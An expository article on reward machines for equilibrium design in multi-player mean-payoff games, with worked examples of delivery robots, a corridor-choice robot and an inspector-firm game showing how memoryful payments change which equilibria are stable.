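# Reward machines as a tool for incentive design in multi-player games

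## Games on graphs, equilibrium and reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads a game step by step and gives the players rewards based on what has happened so far. In games with several players, it is a tool for equilibrium design, the study of how an outsider can change which outcomes of an existing game are stable by adding to the players' rewards. The subject lies between economics, which has long studied incentives, and the part of computer science that models robots, programs and other interacting systems as players in a game.

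### The designer's problem

*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) describes two delivery robots on a grid three squares wide and two high. Each robot shuttles forever between its own pair of diagonally opposite corners. At every step it must move one square, in any direction. Each move costs it 1 unit, and each arrival at the far corner earns it 3. The quickest trip takes two moves and can go through either middle square.

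A robot's earnings don't depend on where the other robot is. The robots can meet on every trip if both use the same middle square, and they never meet if they use different ones, but in either case neither has a reason to change its route. The robots are indifferent between these outcomes, while whoever has to pay for the collisions would prefer that they use different squares.

That party, the designer, cannot redraw the grid, close a square or reprogram the robots, but it can add rewards. Suppose the designer gives the first robot a reward of 1 for each entry into the lower middle square, and the second robot a reward of 1 for each entry into the upper one. Each robot now strictly prefers its own square, and stable outcomes no longer include lasting collisions.

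Equilibrium design resembles what economists call mechanism design, but the two differ in who writes the rules. A mechanism designer writes the game. An auctioneer, for example, decides who may bid, in what order, and what the winner pays. An equilibrium designer has to work with a game that already exists. Gutierrez and colleagues add that a mechanism designer cares about the players' payoffs, whereas an equilibrium designer has its own goal, which the players ignore when they choose. This second difference is less firm, because mechanism design also covers sellers who want to maximise their own revenue. An equilibrium designer also does not have to make its scheme incentive compatible (in mechanism design, this roughly means that honesty is each participant's best policy), so it may reward a few players and neglect the rest.

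In practice, an authority often cannot enforce a ban but can change what each choice costs. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024), the central work on the subject, gives the example of road pricing in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, where a ban may be unenforceable.

### The game as a graph

Computer scientists often represent a game of this kind as a graph. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) compares it to a board game in which all the players move a single token. The token's position is the state of the game, and play never ends. Although no real system runs forever, this abstraction suits systems that must keep working with no obvious last step, such as a dam that has to meet every request for power. Brice's players take turns, while the players in the games here act simultaneously. Turn-taking is the special case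 of simultaneous play in which only one player's action matters in each state.

Najib and Perelli define a game by the following parts:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to $n$, and a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state;
- for each player $i$ and state $s$, a non-empty set of available actions;
- a transition function, which takes the current state and one action from every player and returns the next state;
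- for each player $i$, a weight function $w_i$, where the integer $w_i(s)$ is what player $i$ earns on a visit to state $s$;
- a weight function $w_g$ for the designer, which gives the value of each state to the designer in the same way.

Chance plays no part in the transitions, and every player sees the current state. The designer has weights but no actions.

In the robot game, the state has to record both robots' positions. It also has to record which corner each robot visited last, because a robot earns its 3 only if it has come from the other corner. Gutierrez and colleagues record this with a flag, 0 or 1, attached to each robot's position, so the weight can remain a function of the state alone.

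A strategy specifies a player's action after any course of play. Najib and Perelli model it as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its internal state and its current input. The input is the game state and the output is an action. A strategy may have any finite number of internal states. "Take the lower square on odd trips and the upper square on even trips" is a strategy that needs only a little memory. The players' strategies together determine the whole play. Because the game and the strategies together have only finitely many configurations, the play eventually settles into a cycle.

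### Mean payoff and equilibrium

Over an infinite play a sum of rewards may grow without limit, so each player cares about its mean payoff, the long-run average per step. For a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ the definition is

$$\mathrm{mp}(r) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1}).$$

When a sequence's averages never converge, the "lim inf" is the lowest level they keep returning to. If a play ends in a cycle, the "lim inf" is the average over that cycle.

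A robot on a shortest route earns −1 for the move to the middle and 2 for the arrival (3 for arriving minus 1 for the move). Its running averages are −1, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. A one-time payment of 1,000 would add 1,000/$n$ to the average after $n$ steps, which tends to 0, so a designer who wants to influence such players has to offer recurring payments.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. In symbols, the strategies $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$ form an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i'$,

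$$\mathrm{pay}_i(\sigma) \geq \mathrm{pay}_i(\sigma_{-i}, \sigma_i'),$$

where $\mathrm{pay}_i$ is player $i$'s mean payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else. No robot can average more than 1/2, so any pair of strategies that gives both robots 1/2 is an equilibrium, with collisions or without.

A game can have many equilibria, and the designer may value them very differently. Najib and Perelli define the best equilibrium value, bestNE, as the supremum of the designer's mean payoff over all Nash equilibria, and the worst equilibrium value, worstNE, as the infimum. Suppose the designer of the robot game assigns −10 to every state in which the robots share a square and 0 to every other state. Then bestNE is 0, reached when the robots never meet, and worstNE is −5, reached when they meet on every second step.

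Some games have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whatever the players choose, the loser would rather switch. (The game does have an equilibrium if players may randomise, but the strategies here are deterministic.) For games with no equilibrium, Najib and Perelli set both values to the designer's lowest weight. Without such a convention, a designer could be credited with improving its worst equilibrium when it had in fact eliminated all of them.

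Rewards also cost money, so Najib and Perelli subtract them from the designer's payoff. Under the scheme described above, each robot collects 1 on every second step, so the designer pays an average of 1 per step and every equilibrium is worth −1 to the designer. The scheme raises the worst equilibrium value from −5 to −1 but lowers the best from 0 to −1. Whether it is a good idea depends on which equilibrium the designer expects the robots to reach without it. Najib and Perelli therefore pose two problems. A weak improvement requires rewards that raise the best value by more than a given threshold, and a strong improvement requires the same increase in the worst value.

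### Where reward machines come from

The payments to the robots depend only on the current state, but many useful rewards depend on more than that. Reward machines addressed this difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward. Although someone has to write the reward function, the agent can usually only query it as a black box. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed writing the function as a finite-state machine, so that the agent would have access to the stages of its task and could learn faster.

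Their running example is a building laid out as a grid, where the agent should fetch coffee and take it to an office. Suppose the state of the environment is just the agent's location. A reward that depends only on the state must be the same at the office whether or not the agent has been to the coffee station. If that reward is 1, the agent can get it by going straight to the office without coffee, and if it is 0, the agent gets nothing for a delivery. A reward at the coffee station does not help either, because the agent can collect it repeatedly by stepping on and off that square without ever delivering.

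A machine with two states solves the problem. This version rewards repeated deliveries:

| Machine state | Agent's location | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee station | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Anywhere else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | No coffee | 1 |
| Has coffee | Anywhere else | Has coffee | 0 |

An agent that visits the office, the coffee station, the office and the office again receives rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The reward for visiting the office varies because it depends on the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues also want the agent to avoid the decorations on some squares, so the machine enters a third state when the agent breaks one. The machine then stays in that state permanently and gives no further reward.

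Formally, their machine consists of a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a rule $\delta_u$ for changing state and a rule $\delta_r$ for rewards. At each step, it takes as input a list of the relevant events that are true, such as "at the office". It outputs a number in the simple form and, in the general form, a reward function that is applied to the agent's latest move.

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) refined this definition and described what such machines can express. A machine needs only one state to express any reward that depends only on the present step, called a Markovian reward. With more states, it can reward the same step differently after different histories, provided that a finite automaton can distinguish those histories. It can express loops, sequences and conditions, but it cannot count without limit. For example, it can reward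 every tenth delivery, since ten is a fixed number, but it cannot give rewards only while deliveries outnumber broken decorations, because either count may outgrow any finite memory.

The reward does not depend on history unless the machine's state is left out and only the environment's state is considered. The flag in the robot game works in the same way, except that it is part of the game. A designer who cannot change the game cannot add a flag, but can keep the same information in a separate machine.

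Najib and Perelli adapted reward machines to games. Their reward machine has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ and a reward function $\tau$. It takes the game state directly as input. When the game is in state $s$ and the machine is in state $q$, the machine outputs $\tau(q, s)$, a list of $n$ natural numbers, one for each player, and then moves to state $\delta(q, s)$. The numbers cannot be negative, so the designer can reward players but not penalise them, and a budget caps the total in each step. These rewards are added to weights that the players already have, whereas in the coffee task the machine is the agent's only source of reward. The scheme for the two robots is a memoryless subsidy, which is a reward machine with a single state.

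### Terms for computational difficulty

Much of the theory concerns how hard it is to find a good reward machine, and the results are stated in terms of standard complexity classes. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a graph has a path that visits each vertex exactly once, because the path itself serves as the proof. The class coNP is defined in the same way, but with short proofs for "no" answers. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The terms "hard" and "complete" are used in the same way for other classes. An NP oracle is an imaginary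 subroutine that answers any NP question in one step, and $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may call such an oracle. Exponential time allows about $2^{p(n)}$ steps for inputs of size $n$, where $p$ is a polynomial, and doubly exponential time allows about $2^{2^{p(n)}}$. For example, if $p(n) = n$ and the input has size 5, the first bound is 32 steps and the second is more than four billion.

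An NP-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which remains an open question. It gives no stronger bound on the running time, although people often took "NP-hard" to mean "needs exponential time". The exponential time hypothesis supported that reading. It is a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm for 3-SAT beats every exponential bound of the form $2^{cn}$, though it is still far from polynomial. It does not improve on the best methods for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly $2^n$ steps. These complexity classes also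 don't determine which algorithms are practical. Brice notes that people frequently use exponential-time algorithms, sometimes even where a polynomial one exists, because the polynomial one can be cumbersome to implement or very slow on small inputs.

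## How a reward machine pays players, and why it needs memory

### The product game

When a game is in state $s$ and its reward machine is in state $q$, the machine pays each player $i$ the amount $\tau_i(q, s)$ and moves to state $\delta(q, s)$. Attaching a machine $\mathcal{M}$ to a game $\mathcal{G}$ produces a larger game, the product game, which Najib and Perelli write as $\mathcal{G} \dagger \mathcal{M}$. Its construction has four steps.

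1. **States.** A state of the product game is a pair $(s, q)$. Play starts from the initial game state paired with the machine's initial state, $q_0$. A game with four states and a machine with two give a product with at most eight.
2. **Transitions.** The actions available in $(s, q)$ are those available in $s$. If the players choose the actions $\vec{a}$, the pair changes to $(\mathrm{tr}(s, \vec{a}), \delta(q, s))$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the transition function of the original game. The machine reads only game states, so the players can influence it only through the states they visit.
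3. **Players' weights.** Player $i$ earns $w_i(s) + \tau_i(q, s)$, its original weight plus the payment.
4. **Designer's weight.** The designer receives $w_g(s) - \sum_i \tau_i(q, s)$, its original weight minus everything it pays out in that step.

Combining the game with the reward machine gives a product game of the same kind as the original, so the definitions of strategy, mean payoff and equilibrium apply unchanged. Each state of the product game includes the machine's state, so the payments depend only on the current state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the same property allows standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as Q-learning to work with reward machines.

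The players can always work out the reward machine's current state and what it will pay for, because the machine is deterministic and they see every game state.

### Two kinds of budget

Najib and Perelli's budget, $\beta$, caps the total payment in each step. The earlier subsidy model of Gutierrez and colleagues also has a budget, but it works differently. A subsidy $\kappa$ in that model fixes a reward $\kappa_i(s)$ for each player and state, and its cost is the sum of all these entries:

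$$\mathrm{cost}(\kappa) = \sum_i \sum_s \kappa_i(s) \leq \beta.$$

Najib and Perelli describe their own budget as a capacity in each time step and the earlier one as a total commitment. The scheme for the two robots on the grid shows how much these budgets can differ. It gives each robot a reward of 1 in its own middle square, so a per-step budget of 2 is enough. But a game state records both robots' positions, so the first robot's reward is a separate entry for every position the second might occupy, and the total commitment adds up all these entries.

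Neither budget measures what the designer spends, which depends on how often the players visit the rewarded states. Najib and Perelli subtract this spending from the designer's payoff. In the model of Gutierrez and colleagues, the designer wants the play to satisfy a logical formula, and payments do not count against that goal, so only the budget limits the rewards the designer offers.

Even with a per-step budget, there are infinitely many possible machines. A budget of 1 allows only finitely many subsidies in a given game, but a machine can have any finite number of states.

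### A delivery robot with two corridors

Najib and Perelli's main example has a single player, a robot that should carry goods from location $t$ to location $m$ again and again. It can go through corridor $l$ or corridor $r$, but $r$ is under maintenance and the designer would rather keep the robot out of it. The robot must change location at every step, and Najib and Perelli give it seven possible moves:

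- from $t$ to $l$ or $r$;
- from $l$ to $m$ or back to $t$;
- from $r$ to $m$ or back to $t$;
- from $m$ to $t$.

The robot's own weights are all 0. The designer's weights are 2 at $m$, 1 at $l$, and 0 at $t$ and $r$. The budget is 1 per step, and the designer wants to raise its worst equilibrium value by more than 1/2.

Every loop in this graph passes through $t$, so a play is a series of round trips from $t$, of which there are only four kinds. Without payments the robot earns 0 on all of them, so every play is an equilibrium. The best play for the designer repeats $t, l, m$ and is worth $(0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1$, while the worst alternates between $t$ and $r$ and is worth 0.

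The solution is a machine that pays 1 at $m$ if the robot has arrived through $l$, and nothing otherwise. Najib and Perelli draw it with four states, but two are enough:

| Machine state | Robot's location | Next machine state | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not just at $l$ | $l$ | Just at $l$ | 0 |
| Not just at $l$ | $t$, $r$ or $m$ | Not just at $l$ | 0 |
| Just at $l$ | $m$ | Not just at $l$ | 1 |
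| Just at $l$ | $t$ | Not just at $l$ | 0 |

In the product game, $m$ appears in two versions. If the robot came through $l$, it earns 1 there and the designer receives $2 - 1 = 1$. If it came through $r$, it earns 0 and the designer receives 2. The averages for the four round trips are as follows.

| Round trip | Designer, without machine | Robot, with machine | Designer, with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
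| $t, l$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $t, r$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $t, l, m$ | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $t, r, m$ | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

In a game with one player, an equilibrium is a strategy that maximises that player's payoff. The robot can average 1/3 only by repeating $t, l, m$ forever, possibly after a finite number of other steps. Every equilibrium is therefore worth 2/3 to the designer, and the worst value has risen by 2/3, more than the required 1/2. The best value has fallen from 1 to 2/3. No machine could have raised it above 1, because no play is worth more than 1 to the designer even before payments.

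### What a subsidy without memory can do

A memoryless subsidy pays the same amount at a location no matter how the robot got there. With one player, whole-number payments and a budget of 1, the payment at each of the four locations is either 0 or 1, so there are only sixteen subsidies to check.

If the designer pays at $m$, the robot averages 1/3 by delivering through either corridor, so it has no reason to avoid $r$. An equilibrium in which the robot always uses $r$ is worth $(0 + 0 + 2 - 1)/3 = 1/3$ to the designer.

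Paying at $l$ instead makes the robot turn back before it delivers anything. It averages 1/2 by going back and forth between $t$ and $l$, but only 1/3 by making full deliveries. The designer then gets $(0 + 1 - 1)/2 = 0$. The reward at the coffee station had the same effect in the original reward machine problem.

Paying at both $l$ and $m$ gets the robot to deliver through the intended corridor. It averages 2/3 on that route, compared with 1/2 if it turns back at $l$ and 1/3 if it delivers through $r$. The total commitment would be 2, but the subsidy stays within the per-step budget because the robot is never in both places at once. However, the designer now pays twice per delivery and is left with $(0 + 1 + 2 - 2)/3 = 1/3$.

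The other thirteen subsidies, including the one that pays nothing, have a worst equilibrium value of 0 or less. A memoryless subsidy can therefore guarantee at most 1/3, which is below the threshold. Najib and Perelli say this is because the incentive has to depend on which path the robot took to $m$. With the subsidy at $l$ and $m$, the designer can steer the robot without that information, but only by paying twice as much.

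### Paying less and less often

Najib and Perelli describe a larger machine that does better than the one that pays for every delivery. It pays 1 only after every second delivery through $l$. The robot still can't do better than repeating $t, l, m$, and the designer now pays 1 every six steps, so every equilibrium is worth $(6 - 1)/6 = 5/6$.

The same idea works for any number of deliveries $k$. A machine with $2k$ states can count deliveries through $l$ from 0 to $k - 1$ while also keeping track of whether the robot has just been at $l$. It pays 1 on every $k$-th delivery. Over $3k$ steps the designer receives $3k$ and pays 1, so every equilibrium is worth

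$$\frac{3k - 1}{3k} = 1 - \frac{1}{3k}.$$

The value rises from 2/3 to 5/6, 8/9, 11/12 and so on towards 1, but no machine reaches 1. If one did, the payments in the robot's chosen play would have to average 0, because no play is worth more than 1 to the designer before payments. The robot would then earn an average of 0, and since its chosen play is an equilibrium, no other play could earn it more. Every play would therefore be an equilibrium, including the one that alternates between $t$ and $r$, which is worth at most 0.

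A machine with infinitely many states could pay at ever longer intervals, but it would also fail, because its payments would average 0. The designer has to offer a positive average, and any positive average could be made smaller.

Najib and Perelli's algorithms therefore compute values within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. In this example, a machine that counts deliveries must make one payment for every 34 deliveries to get within 0.01 of the limit, so it needs 68 states.

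The players' strategies can cause a similar difficulty in a game without any machine. In another example from Najib and Perelli, two players pass through four locations in each round and can linger at two of them. Each player lingers at a different one to benefit the other, and threatens to stop for good if the other stops. The designer's weights are the negative of player 1's, so the designer does worse the longer the players linger. If they spend $n$ steps at each of the two locations, a round takes $2n + 2$ steps and the designer averages $-n/(2n + 2)$. The average is −1/4 for $n = 1$ and −1/3 for $n = 2$, and it approaches −1/2 as $n$ grows. A larger $n$ requires strategies with more memory, so the worst equilibrium value is again a limit that no finite-memory strategies reach.

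### When memory matters and when small payments would do

The delivery example makes memory look more necessary than it is, because it allows only whole-number payments. Suppose the designer could instead pay the robot a commission of 1% of the designer's own weights, which is 0.01 at $l$ and 0.02 at $m$. This subsidy is memoryless. The robot's average would always be 1% of the designer's gross average, so the robot would choose the play that the designer likes best, and the designer would keep 0.99. With a smaller commission, the designer could get as close to 1 as it wished. The same method works in any one-player game in which the player has no rewards of its own. In the robot example, then, memory serves mainly to keep the average payment small when no single payment can be less than 1.

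Other goals need memory no matter how large the payments are. Suppose both corridors are in good repair and the designer wants the robot to alternate between them so that they wear evenly. Under a memoryless subsidy, the robot's average payoff from alternating is the average of its payoffs from the two round trips $t, l, m$ and $t, r, m$. If alternating is the best the robot can do, the two round trips must be equally good, so using one corridor forever pays just as well. No memoryless subsidy can therefore make alternation the only equilibrium. A reward machine can do this by paying at $m$ only when the robot has switched corridors since its last delivery.

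Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, prove a general version of this point for taxes. Their designer can impose any non-negative tax and wants the play to satisfy a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for properties of infinite plays such as "always safe". A static scheme always charges the same tax for the same actions in the same state. A dynamic scheme is a finite-state machine that can vary the tax, and unlike Najib and Perelli's machine it reads the players' actions. They construct a game where a dynamic scheme makes every equilibrium satisfy the formula, but no static scheme can. If the designer needs only one equilibrium to satisfy the formula, memory doesn't help in their model. A static tax can make all actions cost the same, so that players pursue only their own goals, and any equilibrium possible under another scheme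 is also an equilibrium under this one.

Memory can also save the designer money when work takes effort and the designer cannot see how hard a player is working. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, study one agent acting for a fixed number of steps in an environment with random outcomes. The designer sees which states the agent reaches but not its actions. They prove that payments based on history sometimes leave the designer strictly better off than any payments based only on the current step and state. The designer can use the history to threaten to withhold later payments from an agent that has strayed from the intended path. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) also observes that punishment requires a policy that records what the agent did earlier.

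A variation on the delivery robot example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that corridor $l$ costs the robot 1/2 more than corridor $r$. At $m$, careful unloading costs it 1 and succeeds with probability 3/4, while careless unloading costs nothing and succeeds with probability 1/4. The designer sees only whether the unloading succeeded. The smallest bonus for success that makes care worthwhile is 2. With that bonus, the robot's expected gain is 1/2 whether it is careful ($3/4 \times 2 - 1$) or careless ($1/4 \times 2$), and we assume it breaks ties in the designer's favour.

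Without memory, the designer must also pay 1/2 at $l$ to make up for the more expensive corridor, so it expects to pay $3/2 + 1/2 = 2$ per delivery. Memory lets the designer restrict the bonus to robots that came through $l$. The surplus of 1/2 at $m$ then covers the cost of the corridor, and the designer expects to pay 3/2 per delivery.

Bollini and colleagues show that such a designer can store a single number instead of the whole history. This number, the "promise", is how much the agent can still expect to earn by following the designer's plan. They also show that a nearly optimal scheme with promises can be computed in polynomial time, whereas even approximating the best memoryless scheme is NP-hard. The delivery counter in the robot example works much like a promise, because it determines how soon the robot will receive its next payment.

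### Discounting and outside options

Najib and Perelli's robot will work for an arbitrarily small reward. Its payoff is its long-run average reward, so delay doesn't matter. Working doesn't reduce that payoff, and the robot would get 0 elsewhere, so any positive average is better.

This changes if the robot has an outside option, meaning it can leave permanently at any time for another job that pays $u$ per step. To keep the robot, the designer must pay it an average of at least $u$ per step, so the limit on the designer's value falls from 1 to $1 - u$. If $u$ is 1/10, a payment every third delivery is enough because it gives the robot 1/9 per step, but a payment every fourth delivery gives it only 1/12, so the robot leaves. A cost of working has the same effect as an outside wage, because the payments must cover it.

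Discounting means that the player values a reward less the later it comes. On its own, it would not stop the designer from paying rarely. A distant payment is still worth something, and the robot's alternatives are still worth nothing. Combined with an outside option, however, it restricts the designer much more than the outside option alone. Let a reward that comes one step later count for only $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. If the machine pays 1 at the end of every $3k$ steps, then at the start of such a period the robot values the arrangement as much as a steady wage per step of

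$$\frac{(1 - \gamma)\,\gamma^{3k-1}}{1 - \gamma^{3k}}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are:

| Deliveries per payment | Designer's value if the robot stays | Robot's long-run average | Equivalent steady wage with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.005 |

With an outside wage of 0.1, the discounting robot stays if the machine pays for every second delivery but leaves if it pays for every third. Staying is worth least just after a payment, when the next one is furthest away. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) states the general condition that, after every possible history, the agent's expected future utility must be at least 0, the value of leaving. A player that cares only about its long-run average meets such a condition at every point of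 the payment cycle or at none, but a discounting player may meet it just before a payment and fail it just after.

A machine with a per-step budget of 1 can pay the robot at most 1 per step on average. If the outside job pays more than that, no machine with this budget can keep the robot at work, however many states it has.

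## How paying one player changes what the others do

In a one-player game, the designer only has to make the desired play the most profitable one. With several players, a play can be stable even if one of them could gain for a while by deviating, because the others would retaliate. Whether a payment changes the outcome therefore depends on what each player could still earn after the others retaliate.

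### The punishment-value test

Suppose player $i$ departs from the expected play, and from then on all the others act together to hold its payoff down. The highest mean payoff that player $i$ can still obtain from state $s$ is its punishment value there:

$$\mathrm{pun}_i(s) = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} \mathrm{pay}_i(\sigma_{-i}, \sigma_i), \quad \text{with play starting from } s.$$

The other players, acting as punishers, fix their strategies, and player $i$ then chooses its best reply. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, compute player $i$'s resulting payoff by turning the simultaneous game into a turn-based one. In each state the punishers announce their actions, and then player $i$ picks its own. The punishers need no memory, because one fixed joint action for each state is enough.

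Now take a play that visits the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ while the players choose the joint actions $\vec{a}^0, \vec{a}^1, \vec{a}^2, \dots$. If player $i$ alone switches to action $b$ at step $k$, the game moves to the state $\mathrm{tr}(s_k, (\vec{a}^k_{-i}, b))$. Some Nash equilibrium produces the play exactly when

$$\mathrm{pay}_i \geq \mathrm{pun}_i\big(\mathrm{tr}(s_k, (\vec{a}^k_{-i}, b))\big) \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ step } k \text{ and available action } b,$$

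where $\mathrm{pay}_i$ is player $i$'s mean payoff from the play. In other words, at every point where a player could depart, it must already be getting at least what it could secure afterwards. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) gives the test in essentially this form, and Ummels and Wojtczak prove an equivalent version. Brice calls the corresponding test for turn-taking games folklore.

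The proof has two parts. If the condition fails at some point, player $i$ can follow the play up to that point, switch to $b$ and then defend itself. This earns it more than the play would have, so the play was not stable. If the condition holds everywhere, the players can agree to follow the play and to punish the first one who departs from it. That player may earn a lot in the step where it departs, but a single step has no effect on a long-run average.

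Matching pennies, which has no equilibrium, is an example of a game that fails the test. Suppose the players repeat it forever and the winner of each round gets 1. A punished player can work out which face the other will show next and win every round, so both players have a punishment value of 1. But they cannot both average 1, so no play passes the test.

The test assumes that the players can tell who departed. Ummels and Wojtczak guarantee this by letting the players observe each other's actions. Najib and Perelli's strategies depend only on game states, so if departures by two different players lead to the same state, the others may not know whom to punish. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015) handles this with a "suspect game", which tracks which players might have departed. The examples below avoid the problem by recording the last pair of moves in the game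 state.

The test also relies on deterministic strategies. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that if players may randomise, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a game has an equilibrium.

### What a one-player machine can change

The test has a simple consequence for a one-player machine, which pays only one designated player. This consequence is a deduction from the test, not a published theorem.

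Let player 1 be the paid player and player $j$ any other. Player $j$ has the same weights in the product game as in the original, so every play gives it the same payoff. Its punishment values are also unchanged, because the machine gives the punishers no new way to hurt player $j$ and gives player $j$ no new defence. The machine does not affect which game states the players can reach, and its own state depends only on game states they have already seen. Player $j$'s side of the test is therefore the same as in the original game.

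The machine changes only player 1's condition for stability. It can add to what player 1 earns from the play and raise what player 1 could secure by deviating from it. A flat payment of 1 in every step raises both amounts by 1, so it doesn't change which plays are stable. To do that, the payments have to depend on what happens in the game.

Najib and Perelli call strategies that are stable for everyone except one player $i$ an $i$-fixed Nash equilibrium. A machine that pays only player 1 can select from the plays of the original game's 1-fixed equilibria, but it cannot add to them. No payment to player 1 will stabilise a play that gives an unpaid player less than that player's punishment value. A payment can still change what the unpaid players do, because an equilibrium is a joint play. Once player 1 insists on certain moves, some of the others' moves may no longer be compatible with their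 own conditions.

Sometimes only the paid player needs to adapt. In the game with two delivery robots, the designer can pay the first robot 1 whenever it enters a middle square that the second robot is not in. The second robot is still indifferent between the two squares, but the first can anticipate the second's route and take the other square, which guarantees the first robot an average payoff of 1 instead of 1/2. No equilibrium then has lasting collisions, and the designer pays 1/2 per step, compared with 1 under the scheme that rewards both robots.

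### Paying an inspector

An inspection game shows how a payment to one player can change another's behaviour. In each round, an inspector chooses to inspect or idle, and at the same time a firm chooses to comply or cheat. The designer cares only about compliance. Each state records the last pair of moves, with weights as follows.

| Inspector | Firm | Inspector earns | Firm earns | Designer receives |
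|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects | Complies | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Inspects | Cheats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idles | Complies | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Idles | Cheats | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both players have a punishment value of 1. The inspector can always earn 1 by idling and can never earn more. The firm can always earn 1 by complying, and it cannot earn more if the inspector inspects in every round.

Because strategies have finite memory, the play ends in a cycle. Let $c$ be the share of rounds in the cycle in which the firm complies, $u$ the share in which it cheats unseen, and $v$ the share in which the inspector catches it cheating. The firm averages $c + 2u$, which must be at least 1. Since $c + u + v = 1$, this simplifies to

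$$u \geq v.$$

The firm's only condition is that it gets away with cheating at least as often as the inspector catches it, and no payment to the inspector can change that condition.

Without payments, the inspector has to average 1, so it idles in every round of the cycle. Then $v$ is 0, and the firm's condition holds however often it cheats. If the firm always cheats, the designer gets 0, and if it always complies, the designer gets 4. The firm can be kept complying even though nobody inspects it, because the inspector would respond to any cheating by inspecting forever, and the firm would then average no more than the 1 it already gets.

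Suppose the designer pays the inspector 1 for each inspection. The inspector then earns 1 whatever it does, so its condition always holds, and every play with $u \geq v$ becomes an equilibrium. In one of these, the firm cheats in every round and the inspector inspects every second round. The firm averages $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$, which is just enough for an equilibrium, and the designer averages $(-1 + 0)/2 = -1/2$. The best equilibrium is still worth 4 to the designer, but the worst has fallen from 0 to −1/2. A subsidy that only makes the paid player indifferent can therefore leave the designer worse off than no subsidy.

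A payment of 2 per inspection, by contrast, lets the inspector guarantee itself 2 by inspecting. It can't average 2 in any other way, so it inspects in every round of the cycle. The firm then never gets away with cheating, so $u$ is 0. Its condition requires $v$ to be 0 as well, so the firm always complies, even though it receives no payment. The only outcome left is inspection with compliance, which is worth $4 - 2 = 2$ to the designer.

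The designer can pay less by using memory. For example, a two-state machine can pay 1 for an inspection and then 2 if the inspector inspects again in the next round.

| Machine state | Inspector's last move | Next machine state | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Inspected | Second round | 1 |
| First round | Idled | First round | 0 |
| Second round | Inspected | First round | 2 |
| Second round | Idled | First round | 0 |

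An inspector that always inspects averages $(1 + 2)/2 = 3/2$ per round. If it always idles, it gets its usual 1 per round. If it inspects once and then idles, it gets 1 from the machine and 1 from idling, for the same average of 1. Constant inspection is therefore the only way to average 3/2, and the firm has to comply as before. The designer receives $4 - 3/2 = 5/2$.

Longer blocks are cheaper still. A machine with $k$ states can pay 1 for each inspection but 2 for every $k$-th one in a row. The inspector averages $1 + 1/k$ if it never idles and 1 if it never completes a block, so it never idles. The designer's value is

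$$4 - \left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) = 3 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

The payment of 1 per round compensates the inspector for not idling, and the extra $1/k$ makes it strictly prefer inspection. As in the delivery example, the extra can be any positive amount, however small. Without it, the inspector would be indifferent again and the worst equilibrium would fall back to −1/2.

| Payment to the inspector | Designer's worst equilibrium | Designer's best equilibrium |
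|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| 1 per inspection | −1/2 | 4 |
| 2 per inspection | 2 | 2 |
| 1, then 2 | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| Blocks of $k$ | $3 - 1/k$ | $3 - 1/k$ |

The last three schemes raise the worst equilibrium value but lower the best one. They are strong improvements if the threshold is low enough, but never weak improvements. The best value falls because the best equilibrium of the original game used only the threat of inspection, whereas these schemes pay for inspections in every round. A designer confident that the threat would keep the firm honest would do better not to pay.

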